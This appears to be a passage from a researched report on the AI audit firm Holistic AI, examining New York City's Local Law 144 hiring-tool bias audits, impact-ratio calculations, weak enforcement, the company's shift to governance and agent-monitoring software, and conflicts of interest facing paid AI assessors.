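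According to the OECD catalogue entry, Holistic AI also tests language models with standard test sets and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The tests check for invented facts, toxic language, leaked personal information and other faults. These faults are mostly risks to companies that use AI and the people they deal with. The work is much less relevant to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control.

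### The New York hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was one of the first laws to create a market for AI audits. It applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

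The main calculation is simple. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 24 of 80 from group B.

- Selection rate for group A: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.
- Selection rate for group B: 24 ÷ 80 = 30%.
- Impact ratio for group B: 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Group B's ratio is below 0.8, but it would have been 0.81 if the tool had selected two more of the group's members.

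Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has met the audit requirement, though it could still face a claim under anti-discrimination law. Other auditors have complained about this. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by another audit provider, notes that the law requires no action when a tool falls outside the four-fifths range.

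Missing data can matter more than the choice of threshold. Suppose another 20 people from group B applied without stating their group. If the tool rejected all 20, group B's selection rate would be 24 per cent and its impact ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 20, the rate would be 44 per cent, higher than group A's.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex data were missing for some applicants. Under extreme, worst-case assumptions about these applicants, 70 per cent of the impact ratios for which they could calculate a range might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. Even so, many of the published ratios are too uncertain to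 show whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the law's metric can also miss disparities among the top scorers, because it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 from each group score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them come from one group, the interview rates are 18 and 2 per cent, and the ratio of those rates is 0.11.

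Holistic AI's own researchers, including Koshiyama, criticised this metric before enforcement began. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that it "cannot reliably detect bias" because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. The company deserves credit for publishing this about a calculation it was preparing to sell, but it therefore knew how little a good result on that metric could prove.

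### Weak enforcement

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) coined the title phrase for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it.

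In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department.

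The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Cunningham and Witt were still citing the Comptroller's audit in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* in August 2026, and a web search found no later assessment of whether enforcement had improved.

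### Holistic AI's record as an auditor

Holistic AI has carried out audits under the law. Gerchick and colleagues grouped the 116 audits into 44 published reports and attributed 20 per cent of the reports, or about nine, to Holistic AI. It tied with DCI Consulting as the most common auditor. Holistic AI's clients included Bryq and Paradox, which both sell hiring software.

The audit for another hiring software company, Sense, shows how a vendor can oversell the result. HRTech Cube's *Sense AI Products Pass Bias Audit Conducted by Holistic AI* quotes Koshiyama as being "glad to report that Sense passed these tests successfully". Since the law has no pass mark, "passed" must refer to some other standard, which the article does not give. Sense went further and wrote that the audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. Gerchick and colleagues used that statement as an example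 of a misleading claim. As far as they could tell, the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group and did not reveal whether any demographic data were missing.

Other auditors produced worse audits, including one in the study that used applicant scores from a random number generator. But outsiders cannot check the Sense result without the number of applicants in each group.

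### Unilever and other clients

Holistic AI's best-known client is the consumer goods company Unilever, which uses its governance platform. In an undated brochure, Holistic AI says the arrangement has led to more than 400 technical risk assessments, over 100 AI projects under management and checks on over 50 suppliers. It also reports that 30 per cent of AI projects went from high to low risk.

The first three figures are good evidence that a large company has used the product widely. The 30 per cent figure is harder to interpret. If it refers to the 100 or so projects, about 30 moved from high to low, but the brochure gives no details of who rated them or what changed. A project's rating can fall because engineers fixed a fault, someone supplied a missing document or the first rating was too cautious. The brochure also has no comparison with similar projects outside the platform and no count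 of harms avoided. The 2024 methods paper lists Unilever among its author affiliations, so client and assessor had worked together on the method.

Holistic AI also reportedly evaluated a product for Caseware, which makes software for accountants. A web search found no published account of that work, so the report adds little evidence either way. As a member of the NIST consortium, the company takes part in American work on AI standards, but membership is not an accreditation, and NIST does not endorse members' products.

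### From audits to subscriptions

In September 2023 Holistic AI presented itself as the auditor. *Holistic AI*, its case study on the British government's website, describes a platform for conducting "independent, impartial audits" of hiring tools. By November 2026 its offer had changed. Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144* describes a platform that cleans the data, calculates the impact ratios and drafts the public summary, and includes this note: "You may still need a third-party auditor to sign off."

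The company has also moved into monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Holistic AI's *Guardian Agents* describes software that continuously watches a client's agents and can block requests, revoke access or shut an agent down. Holistic AI reports that the research firm Gartner named it a "representative vendor" of such products. The label confirms that the company is active in the market but doesn't measure how well the product works.

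The New York market is small, which is one reason to look beyond audits. At an invented price of $50,000 per report, the 44 published reports would have brought in $2.2 million, shared among 11 auditors over 16 months. Many other audits may have gone unpublished, but repeat business looks uncertain too. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 to a report from 2024. Few other laws create demand. As Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct*, most AI systems do not have to undergo independent testing.

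Software also suits venture investors better than auditing does. A venture fund needs a few of its companies to grow many times over to make up for those that fail. That is hard for an audit firm, which needs nearly twice as many auditors to serve twice as many clients, while a software company can add customers at much lower cost. Subscriptions also bring in money every year, and a client that has logged hundreds of AI systems on one platform will find switching tedious. The move also fits Tola Capital's focus on business software.

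### What comparable companies have raised

Investors have put substantial sums into companies that sell similar products. Most of these companies sell software rather than independent audits.

| Company | Reported funding | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | $41.3 million in total by July 2024 | AI governance software |
| Geordie AI | $30 million in May 2026 | Software for monitoring and securing AI agents |
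| Disseqt AI | $8 million in November 2026 | Software for testing and monitoring AI |
| AI Score | $5.4 million in September 2026 | Not established |
| Holistic AI | No confirmed amount | Governance software and audits |

Holistic AI's total funding is unknown, so it cannot be ranked on this list. Preqin's unconfirmed figure of $35 million would have put it close to Credo AI in mid-2024. If it has raised only a few million dollars from each of its known investors, it would be well behind.

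Credo AI is probably Holistic AI's closest competitor, and Mozilla Ventures has invested in both. It co-led a funding round for Credo AI in July 2024, four months after announcing its investment in Holistic AI. The fund seems to have been investing in AI governance as a field, so its investment in Holistic AI is weak evidence that it thought the company better than its rivals. An investor in two competitors may learn confidential information about both. Funds usually handle this by limiting what they share, and there is no sign that Mozilla Ventures has misused confidential information.

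### Can a paid assessor be independent?

Clients usually choose and pay their assessors. An auditor that delivers bad news may lose next year's contract, and a client that dislikes one auditor's answer can try another. This can affect results even if no one falsifies anything, because an auditor has to decide which period to examine, which jobs to group together and how to treat missing data. Any of these choices could move a ratio from 0.75 to 0.81.

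Holistic AI's own marketing gives some grounds for concern, because an audit that could have gone badly is more useful to the public than one sold as marketing. In its 2023 case study, Holistic AI told clients that they could "shape how [their system] is presented" in the report and public summary. Letting a client correct a product description is reasonable, but a reader cannot tell whether the client's changes went beyond correction. When it announced the Bryq audit, Holistic AI called the relationship a partnership and wrote that the audit had improved Bryq's reputation and given it a competitive advantage.

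Selling remedies adds a second conflict of interest. It gives an assessor a reason to find problems, which partly offsets its wish to please the client. But once the client has bought the remedy, the assessor has a reason to report that it worked. Agent monitoring makes this worse. If Holistic AI's software determines when to block a client's agent, the company is helping to run the system and would partly be auditing its own work.

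Venture funding could make Holistic AI's assessments either more lenient or stricter. Investors want growth, and losing clients over harsh reports would slow it. But a company with investors' money in the bank can better afford to lose a client than a small consultancy that relies on fees. Which effect is stronger at Holistic AI depends on how much cash it has and how much of its revenue comes from its largest clients, and neither figure is public.

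Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, which is a common defence of AI auditors who are paid the same way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) draws on financial auditing as a model for AI. The comparison is fair, but AI auditors have few of the constraints placed on financial auditors of listed companies, who work under licences, detailed standards and outside inspection. American law also bars those financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Congress tightened the rules after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. For AI, there is no settled understanding even of what an "algorithmic audit" is, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

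New York's independence rules exclude any auditor that helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or that has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The client can still choose and pay the auditor, and there is no licensing system for auditors.

Separating the services would help more. Holistic AI's current approach to Local Law 144 partly does this, because the company prepares the analysis and someone else can sign it off. This provides a real check if the other auditor repeats the calculation from the raw data, but adds little if the auditor only reads Holistic AI's finished tables. In their paper, Koshiyama and colleagues raise but do not answer the related question of whether different bodies should audit and certify a system.

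Accreditation could set minimum standards and make it riskier for auditors to bend them, but someone would have to enforce it, and New York's record is discouraging. Publishing methods is the easiest remedy, and Holistic AI does better on it than on the others, since its founders have described their approach in detail. But if a method leaves the choice of fairness measure to each case, two honest auditors can reach different answers. Outsiders also need the numbers of applicants and selections in each group, and the number whose group is unknown, so that they can redo the calculation and rely less on the auditor.
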